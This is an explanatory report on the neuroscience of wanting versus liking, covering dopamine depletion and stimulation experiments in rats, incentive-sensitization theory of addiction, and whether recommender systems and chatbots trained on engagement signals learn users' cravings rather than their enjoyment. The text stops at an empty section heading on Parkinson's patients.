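# Wanting versus Liking, and What AI Systems Learn from Engagement Signals

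## Wanting, liking and the question for AI training

Wanting and liking are two parts of how people and animals respond to a reward. Wanting is the pull toward the reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it. For example, someone might lie in bed at midnight scrolling through short videos that stopped being fun half an hour ago. Each new clip holds their attention for a few seconds, but hardly any of them gives pleasure, and they would rather be asleep. The app logs which clips played to the end, which ones the person skipped and when the session stopped. A model trained on that log will learn to predict correctly that this person watches short videos at midnight, and the app will serve more of them.

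The system has certainly learned what the person does. Whether it has also learned anything about what they enjoy, or what they would choose on reflection, depends on how closely wanting follows liking and on which of the two drives the logged behavior.

### Four terms

The distinction comes from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, whose technical name for wanting is incentive salience. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes how a cue that a person associates with a reward, such as the smell of coffee, grabs attention, becomes attractive and sets off an urge to get the reward. The urge comes in pulses and runs largely on brain pathways that use dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells. Its strength depends on both the cue and the person's state. Stress, excitement,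 appetite or intoxication can all amplify it. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) gives an example from the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments on self-control. Mischel offered children one marshmallow now or two if they could wait a few minutes, and the children found waiting much harder when a marshmallow was in view.

Liking is the pleasure felt when a reward arrives. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* compares this pleasure to a varnish that particular brain systems add to the bare sensation of sweetness. For the person in bed, liking is the laugh when a clip turns out to be funny, while wanting is the urge to watch the next clip, which they feel before they know whether it is funny.

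In everyday speech, "wanting" also covers something calmer, as when someone wants to learn Spanish. Berridge and Robinson distinguish the two senses by putting the technical word in quotation marks. In this report, wanting always means the pull, and the calmer kind is called considered desire. A considered desire is a conscious desire for a goal, based on what the person expects to be good. The person with the phone has a considered desire to sleep, but may still watch the next clip even if that desire is sincere.

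Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a desire or of acting on it. It differs from considered desire, though the two often coincide. Someone may deliberately plan an evening around looking up a former partner's photographs, expecting some satisfaction from it, and still wish to be rid of the desire. Wanting is even less closely tied to approval. *The Addict in Us all*, a philosophical treatment of the same brain research, distinguishes desires that come from incentive salience, which move people independently of their judgments about what is valuable or even pleasant, from cognitive desires, which depend on those judgments. A disowned craving is a desire that moves someone to act when that person, on reflection, does not want it to.

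### Why wanting and liking usually go together

Wanting and liking usually go together, so people rarely need separate words for them. People learn to want what has pleased them before. Bodily states also affect both in the same way. Hunger makes food more attractive and better tasting, and a full stomach reverses both effects. Wanting tends to match considered desire too, and adds some urgency, which is how someone who plans to cook dinner ends up getting off the sofa. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a psychological review, treats it as normal for people to want a thing in proportion to the pleasure it gives, and names addiction as the most prominent exception.

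The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls sees a deeper reason for the match. His theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is that genes specify certain things as goals. A single specification makes the animal work for the goal and also produces the emotion when the animal reaches it, so evolution would not have to build the pursuit and the pleasure separately.

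The match between wanting and liking also makes behavior useful as evidence of what people enjoy. If people mostly pursue what they enjoy, a company can count what they pursue instead of asking them. Economists call a version of this the revealed-preference assumption, which holds that people's choices show what they want. TikTok tells its users that its system draws on the videos they have viewed, liked or shared to predict which content they are "likely to enjoy". Inferring enjoyment from viewing is reasonably safe as long as wanting and liking match.

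Berridge and Robinson once thought that wanting and liking always went together. They changed their minds when rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed every sign of pleasure at the taste of sugar. In *The neural basis of drug craving*, Robinson and Berridge (1993) applied the idea to addiction. They proposed that in some people, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system lastingly oversensitive, so that drugs and reminders of drugs exert a stronger and stronger pull. In their account, the systems that produce liking do not become more sensitive, so craving can grow into compulsion while pleasure stays level or even falls.

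Robinson and Berridge built the theory to explain drug addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they explain that brain-imaging evidence later persuaded them that some people may develop the same oversensitivity to gambling, food or sex without any drug. A video app doesn't deliver a drug either, but applying the claim to it requires a separate argument.

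### How engineers train a system on behavior

A recommender system is software that decides which videos, posts or products a person sees, and in what order. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that most of these systems work by predicting engagement. The app logs engagement signals, which are recorded behaviors that the company uses as evidence of value, such as clicks, replies, return visits and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item). Engineers then train a model to predict those signals. The model is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, and training means running it on past cases and adjusting the settings to reduce its errors. When the person next opens the app, the system predicts how they will respond to each candidate item and puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. The app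 logs the person's responses, which are used in the next round of training.

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, so the middle of the loop is open to inspection there. The model that X (2026) describes takes in a user's history of engagement together with a batch of candidate posts. For each post it estimates the probability of a range of actions, fifteen of them by the count in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press account. They include liking the post, replying, sharing, clicking, dwelling on it and following its author, and also muting or blocking the author and reporting the post. A simple formula turns the estimates into one number:

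Final score = Σ (weight of the action × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. X's engineers have also removed all hand-made features and most rules of thumb, so the model learns what is relevant to each user from past engagement.

The choice of weights can decide which clip ranks first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that lingering on a clip counts 1, a like counts 2 and a block counts −20. The first of two clips has an 80% chance of making the person in bed linger, a 2% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.80 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.82. The second has a 40% chance of making them linger, a 15% chance of a like and the same chance of a block, so it scores 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.68. The first clip ranks higher, even though it is less likely to please the person.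 If the weight of a like rises from 2 to 5 and the predictions stay the same, the scores become 0.88 and 1.13, and the second clip ranks higher.

Other platforms make similar predictions. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists how much time a user is likely to spend on a post as one of the predictions behind the feed. For short videos, Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* includes the chance that the user will watch for less than three seconds. Meta also surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile, so not all of its signals come from observed behavior.

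Companies can use engagement to choose between whole recommender systems as well as between posts. They try a new system on some users, compare them with the rest, and keep the version with the better numbers. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports a test of this kind at a major video-streaming platform. The researchers built a measure of how curious a recommendation makes people, checked it against people's own reports, and added it to the recommender's objective. Engagement was significantly higher than with the existing system, which they presented as the business case. Curiosity draws people to a video before they know whether it is any good, so a stronger draw would be expected to raise engagement. The increase doesn't show how much people enjoyed the videos.

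Developers can train a chatbot in much the same way. They log whether users approve of a reply, or whether they send another message, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict this from the reply. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model, or generate several replies and keep the one that scores highest. Unlike a feed's recommender, which chooses among things other people have made, a chatbot writes its own output, so training can shape the content itself, down to the closing question that invites another message.

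### The argument in four steps

Put the psychology and the engineering together and there is a worrying argument, which runs like this:

1. Wanting can exceed liking.
2. Engagement signals record wanting more than liking.
3. Training on those signals selects what raises wanting.
4. What the training selects includes cravings that users disown.

Each step can fail separately, and the steps need quite different evidence, from neuroscience to people's judgments about their own lives.

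Rolls accepts that cue-driven wanting contributes to addiction. But if a single specification produces both pursuit and pleasure, the gap between them may be narrower than Berridge and Robinson believe. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the dissociation "apparent". A more likely problem is scope, because wanting might far exceed liking only in people with an addiction. In that case, most users' clicks would track their enjoyment tolerably well, and a model trained on everyone's clicks would mostly learn what people enjoy.

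The claim about signals is harder to judge in general because the signals differ so much. Milli and colleagues note that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, click on it to find out more, or watch "addictive videos out of temptation". Only the last of these looks much like wanting without liking. They also regard pressing the like button as better evidence of value than a click, so a system that relies on likes could partly avoid the problem. Some engagement may reflect neither wanting nor liking. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies content that people merely put up with, and found that modestly relabeling the signals from it improved retention (how many users keep coming back). If tolerated videos make up much of the log, the system is learning from noise rather than from craving. That problem is less troubling, and companies apparently have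 a commercial reason to fix it.

Even when a signal records wanting, training on it may not select for wanting, because content can also keep people watching in other ways. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically distinguishes two ways content can hold people's attention. It can be more "moreish", so that it keeps the user hooked, or it can take longer to deliver less, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second kind wastes people's time without making them crave anything. Platforms also don't have to optimize for the raw signal. In the model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), optimizing for engagement can leave users much worse off, but a sufficiently patient platform that takes account of their benefit can come close to the best possible result for both engagement and user benefit.

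The remaining question is whether users approve of their own desires. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models people whose consumption departs from their stated preferences, and quotes Saint Paul on the experience: "I do not understand my own actions." The extreme case is the addict who sincerely wants to abstain and relapses anyway. But people don't necessarily reject a desire because it is strong. Hungry people rarely object to wanting dinner, and plenty of viewers who stay up for one more episode would do it again. Behavior logs and brain scans don't record whether people approve of their desires, so the evidence has to come from asking them, with the usual problems of self-reports.

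Engagement training could be harmful even if a step in the argument fails. Angry replies and padded videos are bad for users whatever dopamine is doing. The last step, taken literally, is also a weak claim, because it would be true if a system selected even one craving that the user disowns. The share of the feed that works that way matters much more to the person awake at midnight.

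## How experiments separated wanting from liking

Most of the evidence that wanting can exceed liking comes from rats. The experiments began as a test of the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. This was the dominant view by the 1980s, and Berridge and Robinson shared it.

Researchers had good reasons to believe that dopamine produces pleasure. Food, sex and addictive drugs all activate dopamine systems. Animals work less for food after a dose of a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Rats that lose almost all their dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, yet they starve with food in front of them unless they are fed artificially. The neuroscientist Roy Wise explained such results with the anhedonia hypothesis, which holds that an animal without dopamine stops eating because food no longer pleases it (anhedonia is the inability to feel pleasure). Wise later withdrew the claim, but journalists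 continued to call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, questioned whether an animal's pursuit of food shows how much it enjoys the food. Researchers had judged how rewarding a food was by how much an animal ate, what it chose or how hard it worked. These all measure pursuit, and they indicate pleasure only if animals always want a reward as much as they like it. This is the revealed-preference assumption applied to rats, and researchers who rely on it cannot detect an animal that enjoys food without pursuing it.

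### Measuring liking by facial reactions

Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on pursuit, so he used the taste-reactivity test. Babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one on the day they are born. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, and rats have their own versions. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head and rub its chin.

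In the 1998 experiments, the researchers ran a millilitre of solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube over one minute. They filmed the rat's face in a mirror under the transparent floor and counted the movements in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. The rat doesn't have to approach the food, choose it or work for it, so the test works even for an animal that doesn't pursue anything.

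The faces reflect more than sweetness, because they change when the taste stays the same and only its pleasantness changes, for instance with hunger or after a rat has learned to associate the taste with illness. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes an example with salt. Rats normally make disgust faces at a solution three times as salty as seawater, but when their bodies lack sodium, they make as many liking faces at it as at sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a small reward region at the base of the forebrain, also begin to fire as vigorously to the salt as to sugar.

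### Taking dopamine away

An earlier study by Berridge and Robinson had already found normal faces in rats that had lost an average of 85 percent of their dopamine, but the remainder might have been enough for pleasure. The faces might also have been reflexes. A rat still gapes at quinine after its brainstem is disconnected from its forebrain. Losing dopamine might have had a similar effect, with the brainstem still producing liking faces while the forebrain registered no pleasure.

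In the 1998 study, 28 rats received a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. The analysis covered the 12 that refused all food throughout the first round of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. On average, these rats lost 90 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region deep in the forebrain, and 74 percent in the nucleus accumbens, a smaller region next to it that is central to reward. Eight lost more than 98 percent in the neostriatum, but only three lost about 99 percent in both regions. Accounts of this experiment usually mention a loss of 98 to 99 percent, which describes the worst-affected animals.

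The 12 rats still made as many liking faces at sugar as healthy rats did, and they made more when the solution was sweeter. The eight with the heaviest losses in the neostriatum made more than the healthy rats, averaging 5.9 against 3.3. The 12 rats also reacted normally to quinine.

To test whether the faces were reflexes, the researchers gave eight of the rats a new sweet solution and then an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, the rats reacted to the solution with disgust, as healthy rats did. A brainstem cut off from the forebrain can't learn this, so the forebrain must still have been evaluating the taste. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more pleasant to normal rats, also increased liking faces in the rats without dopamine. In the three worst-affected animals, the count rose from about 5 to 14, but the increase wasn't statistically significant with so few animals.

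Three rats is a small sample, and one of them still made liking faces at the sweet solution after the illness, alongside its new disgust. But if dopamine carried pleasure, liking should have fallen at some point as dopamine loss went from partial to near-total, and the experiments found no such fall.

Experiments with drugs that block dopamine receptors led to the same conclusion, after some dispute. Parker and colleagues had found that one blocker, pimozide, gradually reduced facial expressions of liking if the sweet taste continued for more than a few minutes. But the crucial evidence failed to replicate when the two laboratories re-examined it together.

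Another measure still suggests that dopamine affects liking. Rats lick in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when an experimenter dilutes the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) reviews studies in which dopamine blockers also shortened the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, which Berridge co-wrote, argues, however, that a rat has to approach the spout and drink by itself, so its licking depends on motivation as well as pleasure.

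That is a fair point about licking, but if researchers reclassify every measure that dopamine affects as a measure of wanting, no result could count against the theory. The reply works because evidence from learned aversions, salt hunger and drugs such as diazepam independently supports taste reactivity as a measure of liking.

### Turning dopamine up

Depletion produces liking without wanting. The person scrolling at midnight has the opposite problem, and the evidence for that comes from stimulating the system.

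Berridge and Elliot Valenstein placed electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region where stimulation makes rats eat. The rats ate avidly while the current was on, but they didn't make more liking faces and, if anything, showed more disgust. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the current made the rats eat even though the food tasted no better to them, and perhaps slightly worse. The experiment's weakness is that an electrode in that region activates many systems besides dopamine.

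Berridge and colleagues describe an experiment on rats that had learned to associate a cue with sugar. The experimenters let the rats work for sugar without delivering any, and presented the cue for 30 seconds at a time. The rats worked harder whenever the cue was on. A tiny injection of amphetamine, which raises dopamine activity, into the nucleus accumbens made them work even harder during the cue, but not at other times. If the drug had simply made the rats more energetic, they should have worked harder throughout. The drug also didn't change their facial expressions of liking for sugar. Mice with a mutation that keeps more dopamine active between their nerve cells also show more wanting without more liking.

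*What is the role of dopamine in reward* also discusses a problem for the theory. Some drugs that raise dopamine make people euphoric, as the pleasure hypothesis predicts.

### Monkeys and people

The link between dopamine and motivation looks similar in monkeys. *D1- and D2-like receptors differentially mediate the effects of dopaminergic transmission* (2021) reports that after monkeys received a dopamine blocker, the size of an expected reward had less influence on whether they would work for it and how quickly. Their intake and their preference for sugar water didn't change. The researchers inferred that pleasure was intact, but they tested this in only two monkeys. Intake and preference also depend partly on motivation, so they are weaker evidence about liking than facial reactions.

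People can say how much they want and like something. Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which suppressing dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so it provides a natural version of the depletion experiment. Patients often become apathetic, and doctors have described some of them as anhedonic. Yet such patients rated the taste of sugar and chocolate or vanilla milkshakes as highly as other people did, even if they had little interest in seeking them out.

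The human results agree with the rat results, but the human experiments measure something slightly different. A person who rates how much they want a milkshake may be reporting a considered desire as well as the urge the cue triggers, and a single rating can't separate the two.

### Where liking comes from

To find what produces liking if dopamine doesn't, researchers inject tiny amounts of a drug at different points in rats' brains and look for places where the injection increases liking faces. They have found only a few, which they call hedonic hotspots.

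One hotspot occupies about a cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens, less than a tenth of that structure. A drug that mimics the brain's own opioids doubles or triples liking faces for sugar when it reaches this spot. Anandamide, an endocannabinoid (a natural brain chemical that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis), more than doubles them in an overlapping area. Another opioid hotspot lies in the rear half of the ventral pallidum. More recent studies have found hotspots in the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) maps another. Berridge Lab guesses that a human hotspot might be about a cubic centimetre, but the measured sizes come from rats.

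Almost anywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, the same opioid drug makes rats eat more, as it does in the hotspot, but it doesn't make them like the taste more. In one small area further back, it reduces liking while still increasing eating. So opioids can produce wanting without liking too, and the difference between wanting and liking isn't simply a difference between two brain chemicals.

Liking also seems harder to increase than wanting. The two main hotspots have to work together to increase liking, and if a drug blocks opioid receptors in one, stimulating the other no longer has that effect. Stimulation still increases wanting, however, when the block is in the ventral pallidum. Berridge and colleagues conclude that the brain systems for wanting are more widespread, more chemically varied and easier to activate. They suggest this may be why people sometimes want something more than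 they like it. If they are right, there are more ways to raise wanting alone than to raise both together.

### A cue that became attractive overnight

In these experiments wanting came apart from pleasure. Another experiment separated it from learning, by showing that a cue can gain its pull before the animal has any chance to learn that the reward has improved. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used rats that had never been short of salt. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the addiction theory.)

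A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a very salty solution ran into the rat's mouth. A second lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no solution. The rats had only ever found the salt disgusting, but when the salt lever appeared they approached it at once, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever stayed the same, and they still ignored the third. Some days later, after their sodium levels had recovered,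 the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, again before they had retasted the solution at that strength.

The experiment shows that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the state of the animal's body at the time, as well as on what it has learned. It doesn't show wanting without liking, because the two rose together, as they usually do in natural hunger. More than 80 percent of the rats also made liking faces toward the end of the lever's presentation, and they liked the salt when they finally tasted it.

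### A formula for the pull of a cue

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already put this idea into mathematics, after similar results from recordings of neurons. Their starting point was a standard model of learning, in which an animal stores a value for each cue based on the rewards that have followed it. They added a factor κ (the Greek letter kappa) for the animal's current state:

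Current pull of the cue = r̃(r, κ) + γV

Here r is the learned value of the immediate reward, and r̃ is that value adjusted for the animal's current state. V is the learned value of what comes next, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces V because it lies further in the future. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. An appetite for the reward raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it toward 0. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt strengthens the pull of cues for salt but does not affect cues for sugar.

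The adjustment takes one of two forms:

r̃(r, κ) = κ × r, when the cue stays attractive or neutral

r̃(r, κ) = r + log κ, when the cue changes from repulsive to attractive or the reverse

Suppose a sugar cue has a learned value of 1.3, the figure Zhang and colleagues used in their simulations, and nothing else follows the sugar. If hunger raises κ to 4, the cue's pull becomes 4 × 1.3 = 5.2. If a large meal lowers κ to 0.2, the pull becomes 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26. The learned value is 1.3 in both cases, so the animal has learned nothing new.

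The salt lever requires the additive form. If its learned value is −1.3 and a lack of salt raises κ to 5, multiplying them gives −6.5, so the rat would avoid the lever even more. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the rat approaches. With a weaker appetite and κ at 2, the sum would be −1.3 + 0.69 = −0.61, and the rat would still stay away.

Zhang and colleagues could have reversed the sign by letting κ be negative, but then rats would most want the solution they had hated most. In reality, the least unpleasant of several salty solutions tends to remain the best.

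In *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, Smith and Read (2018) consider the switch between formulas arbitrary. They show that multiplication is enough if a rat values each feature of a solution separately. In their example, a mild solution offers 0.5 units of needed salt and no danger. A strong one offers 1 unit of salt and 1 unit of danger, and danger has a weight of 2. When the need for salt is 1, the mild solution scores 0.5 and the strong one 1 − 2 = −1. When the need rises to 3, the scores become 1.5 and 3 − 2 = 1. Both solutions are now attractive, and the mild one is still better.

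Smith and Read's version is tidier, and it explains why the sign changes when it does. The numbers in both papers are illustrative, and κ was not measured in an animal, so the formula is best read as a precise statement of the theory. It shows how someone could want a thing far more than they expect to enjoy it. If amphetamine raises κ to 4, the sugar cue has a pull of 5.2, while the learned value and the pleasure of the sugar can stay the same.

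### The objection from learning

Many neuroscientists give dopamine a different job. They observed that dopamine neurons often respond more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself. This counts against the pleasure hypothesis, but it fits a theory of learning at least as well as it fits a theory of wanting. On the learning theory, dopamine signals a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got:

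Prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

A positive error raises the stored value of the cue, and a negative error lowers it. McClure, Daw and Montague built a model in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* in which the same prediction-error signal both teaches the animal and biases it toward actions that lead to reward. If that is right, wanting is just the influence of learned value on what the animal does.

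Suppose the person in bed has learned a value of 1.3 for the cue for the next clip, but clips now deliver only 0.5, and the person corrects half of each error. The learned value falls to 0.9 after one clip, to 0.7 after another, and keeps falling toward 0.5. If the pull depended only on this value, it would weaken with each disappointing clip, and wanting could exceed liking only for a while. On Berridge's account the pull can stay high, because κ multiplies whatever value remains.

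Berridge and colleagues reply with several experiments. The rats without dopamine learned to dislike a sweet taste, so at least that kind of learning doesn't need normal dopamine. The 1998 study left open whether such rats can also learn new likes. When a lever predicts food, some rats approach and gnaw the lever, while others go straight to the food tray. The lever predicts the food equally well for both groups, so prediction alone doesn't make a cue attractive.

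The salt lever result is even harder to explain with a simple learning model. In McClure, Daw and Montague's model, a cue's value changes only after the animal experiences the reward again, and these rats hadn't.

Zhang and colleagues add an experiment in which rats received two cues in a row, followed by sugar. The first cue gives the most new information, the second makes rats search the dish most eagerly, and the sugar gives the most pleasure. Amphetamine, or earlier drug doses that had left the dopamine system oversensitive, increased firing in the ventral pallidum mainly in response to the second cue. If the drugs had strengthened the prediction signal, firing should have increased mostly at the first cue.

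These results rule out the idea that a cue's pull is only a stored average of past rewards, but they don't rule out every learning theory. A rat might remember what the salt tasted like and work out that it would now be good, a process that Smith and Read describe as imaginary retasting. Psychologists call this model-based prediction, and it is compatible with any theory of dopamine.

The LessWrong post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares the salt result with experiments by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seem to conflict with it. Their rats, which had learned to press a lever for food while full, didn't press harder when hungry until they had eaten that food while hungry. Berridge and Robinson read such experiments as measuring the animal's expectations about a goal, which are closer to considered desire than to wanting. That would explain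 why a hungry rat has to learn the food's new value before it works harder, while a salt-starved rat goes to the cue at once.

Another rival account is that dopamine makes animals less sensitive to effort, and that a cue need not become more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by John Salamone in which changes in dopamine didn't alter which food rats preferred when neither took work. Dopamine mattered when the better food took work, and raising dopamine made the rats willing to work harder. This account fits the depletion results well, but it doesn't explain as easily why rats approached and gnawed the salt lever, which brought them nothing.

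Dopamine could have more than one of these roles, and none of the three accounts makes it the source of pleasure. The separation of wanting from liking is therefore better supported than Berridge's explanation of it. The explanation matters most to the question of how long wanting and liking can diverge.

### What faces and self-reports can show

A rat's face shows that its brain has reacted to a taste as good or bad, but not whether the rat consciously feels pleasure. Berridge and Robinson accept this, and define liking in their animal work as an objective reaction that may or may not come with a feeling. Inferring felt pleasure from these reactions relies on the resemblance between the facial reactions of rats and babies, and on adults' reports that sweet things are pleasant.

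Self-reports get closer to conscious experience, but people can be wrong about what motivates them. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Similarly, happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice changed how much ordinary adults wanted a drink afterwards, though they noticed no change in how they felt. Someone who says "I don't even want this" may be reporting their considered desire accurately and still be drawn to the thing.

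Taste reactivity also measures liking only for tastes. People have no inborn facial reaction to a good video, and adults, unlike rats and newborns, can fake or suppress a smile. Studies of liking for videos, posts or conversations therefore have to rely mainly on what people say about them.

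## How wanting grows in addiction while liking does not

In the rat experiments, researchers changed wanting without a matching change in liking by destroying neurons, injecting a drug or switching on a current. Incentive-sensitization theory holds that repeated drug use can also increase a person's wanting without a matching increase in liking.

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that people first took a drug because it felt good and later kept taking it to avoid the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge list several facts that this account doesn't explain well. Nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable, yet people get addicted to it. Cocaine causes only weak withdrawal. Many people also relapse months or years after a detoxification program has gotten them through withdrawal.

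### From repeated doses to bursts of craving

In the 1980s, researchers noticed that some effects of drugs grow with repeated use. A rat that gets the same dose of amphetamine at intervals becomes more active each time, and its brain releases more dopamine. This growth is called sensitization, and it is the opposite of tolerance, in which the same dose has less and less effect.

At first, Robinson and Berridge didn't connect sensitization with addiction, because they believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, a sensitized user would enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, and nobody thought that described addiction. Sensitization seemed relevant only after their experiments linked dopamine to wanting.

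According to the theory, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system overreactive in vulnerable people, this change lasts for months or years after they stop, and dopamine drives wanting but not liking. If all three claims are true, a vulnerable user's wanting grows with use, even if their liking does not.

A sensitized dopamine system overreacts only at particular moments, when the person encounters a cue for the drug or vividly imagines taking it, causing a burst of craving. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when they know they can't have one, but they start to crave one as the flight nears its end.

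### Who becomes sensitized

Most people who try a drug don't become addicted to it. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 percent of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge suspect that many of these people never became strongly sensitized. They may have used drugs to fit in, to enjoy themselves or to dull distress, and the theory isn't meant to explain that kind of use.

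This restriction is reasonable, but it could make the theory hard to refute. If someone quits easily, a defender can always reply that the person was never sensitized. A fair test needs a measure of sensitization that doesn't depend on whether the person quit, such as the brain's response to drug cues before a relapse.

Genes, sex, hormones and earlier stress also affect how easily an animal becomes sensitized, and the pattern of drug use has a large effect too. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) describes experiments in which some rats could take cocaine continuously for six hours or more a day, while others typically had access for 5 minutes at a time, with 25-minute waits in between. The second group took much less cocaine in total, but became more motivated to get it and were very prone to relapse.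 Soon after the cocaine stopped, their dopamine response had grown, while that of the rats with continuous access had shrunk.

The rats that used the drug continuously were sensitized too, but the sensitization took longer to show. Researchers found the larger dopamine response when they waited 30 days before testing such rats. Robinson and Berridge conclude that tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitization for days or weeks after heavy use. They repeatedly use this point to explain studies that fail to find what the theory predicts.

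### Working for a dose that felt like nothing

In a study by Fischman and Foltin (1992), cocaine users favored a dose they called worthless. Each press could deliver an infusion into a vein, but the dose was so low that it caused no feeling of pleasure or arousal and no detectable change in the heart or circulation. In a similar study of morphine, people with a history of opioid use worked for a low dose that they took to be placebo. They did not work for a real placebo, so boredom or a habit of pressing can't explain the result.

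Robinson and Berridge read both studies as cases of wanting without any conscious desire for the drug or pleasure from it. The results show that a drug can influence people's choices without giving them pleasure they can report. They are weaker evidence for sensitization, because they don't compare the same people's responses before and after years of drug use. A learning theorist could also say that the tiny dose reinforced the press without making anything more attractive.

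People usually notice their craving. A meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite found that each one-unit increase in measures of craving and cue response was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

### Ten years of drinking

To see whether wanting grows while liking doesn't, researchers have to follow the same people as an addiction develops. In *Subjective Responses to Alcohol*, King, Vena and colleagues (2021) did this with 190 young drinkers in Chicago. At the start, after five years and after ten, the participants had one laboratory session with alcohol and one with a placebo, without knowing which was which. After drinking, they rated whether they liked the effect they were feeling and whether they would like more of what they had drunk.

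At the end of the decade, 39 of the 184 people still in the study had an alcohol use disorder. Their ratings of wanting had risen compared with everyone else's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). They had also liked alcohol more than the others from the first session, and their liking appeared to rise further, but not significantly (p = 0.104).

The pleasure of drinking did not fade as the disorder developed, contrary to the usual account of tolerance. Liking may even have increased, since it trended upward and a larger study might have confirmed the rise. The result also suggests that pleasure helps determine who becomes addicted, because the people who enjoyed alcohol most at the start were among the most likely to develop a problem.

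File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, looked for the same pattern in a single survey of 749 people. Respondents chose what they had overdone in the past year from a list of four kinds of substance and ten behaviors, such as gambling, overeating and watching TV series. They then imagined being about to do it and rated how good they would feel (liking) and how much willpower they would need to resist (wanting). An increase of one standard deviation in how intensely people used the substance or did the activity went with an increase of 0.23 standard deviations in wanting and a decrease of 0.09 in liking.

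The pattern fits the theory, but willpower is a questionable measure of wanting. Heavy users may need more willpower because their use is habitual, or because they have already tried and failed to cut down. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's wanting grew. File and colleagues acknowledge that earlier human studies gave contradictory results and that researchers don't agree on how to measure wanting and liking in people.

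The theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking. It is often misread as also requiring liking to fall, and critics have objected that many addicted people enjoy their drug as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, and accept some of the blame for the confusion, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining moderately.

Experiments on rats show that an animal can want something that hurts it. Researchers put a rod in the cage that gave a mildly painful shock when touched. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. But when the researchers stimulated neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, each time a rat met the rod, the rat kept coming back to touch it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. Pairing the same stimulation with sugar made rats pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, and pairing it with cocaine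 had the opposite effect. Robinson and Berridge call this a proof of principle, and expect that people come to want something they don't like at all only in a few extreme cases.

### Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs

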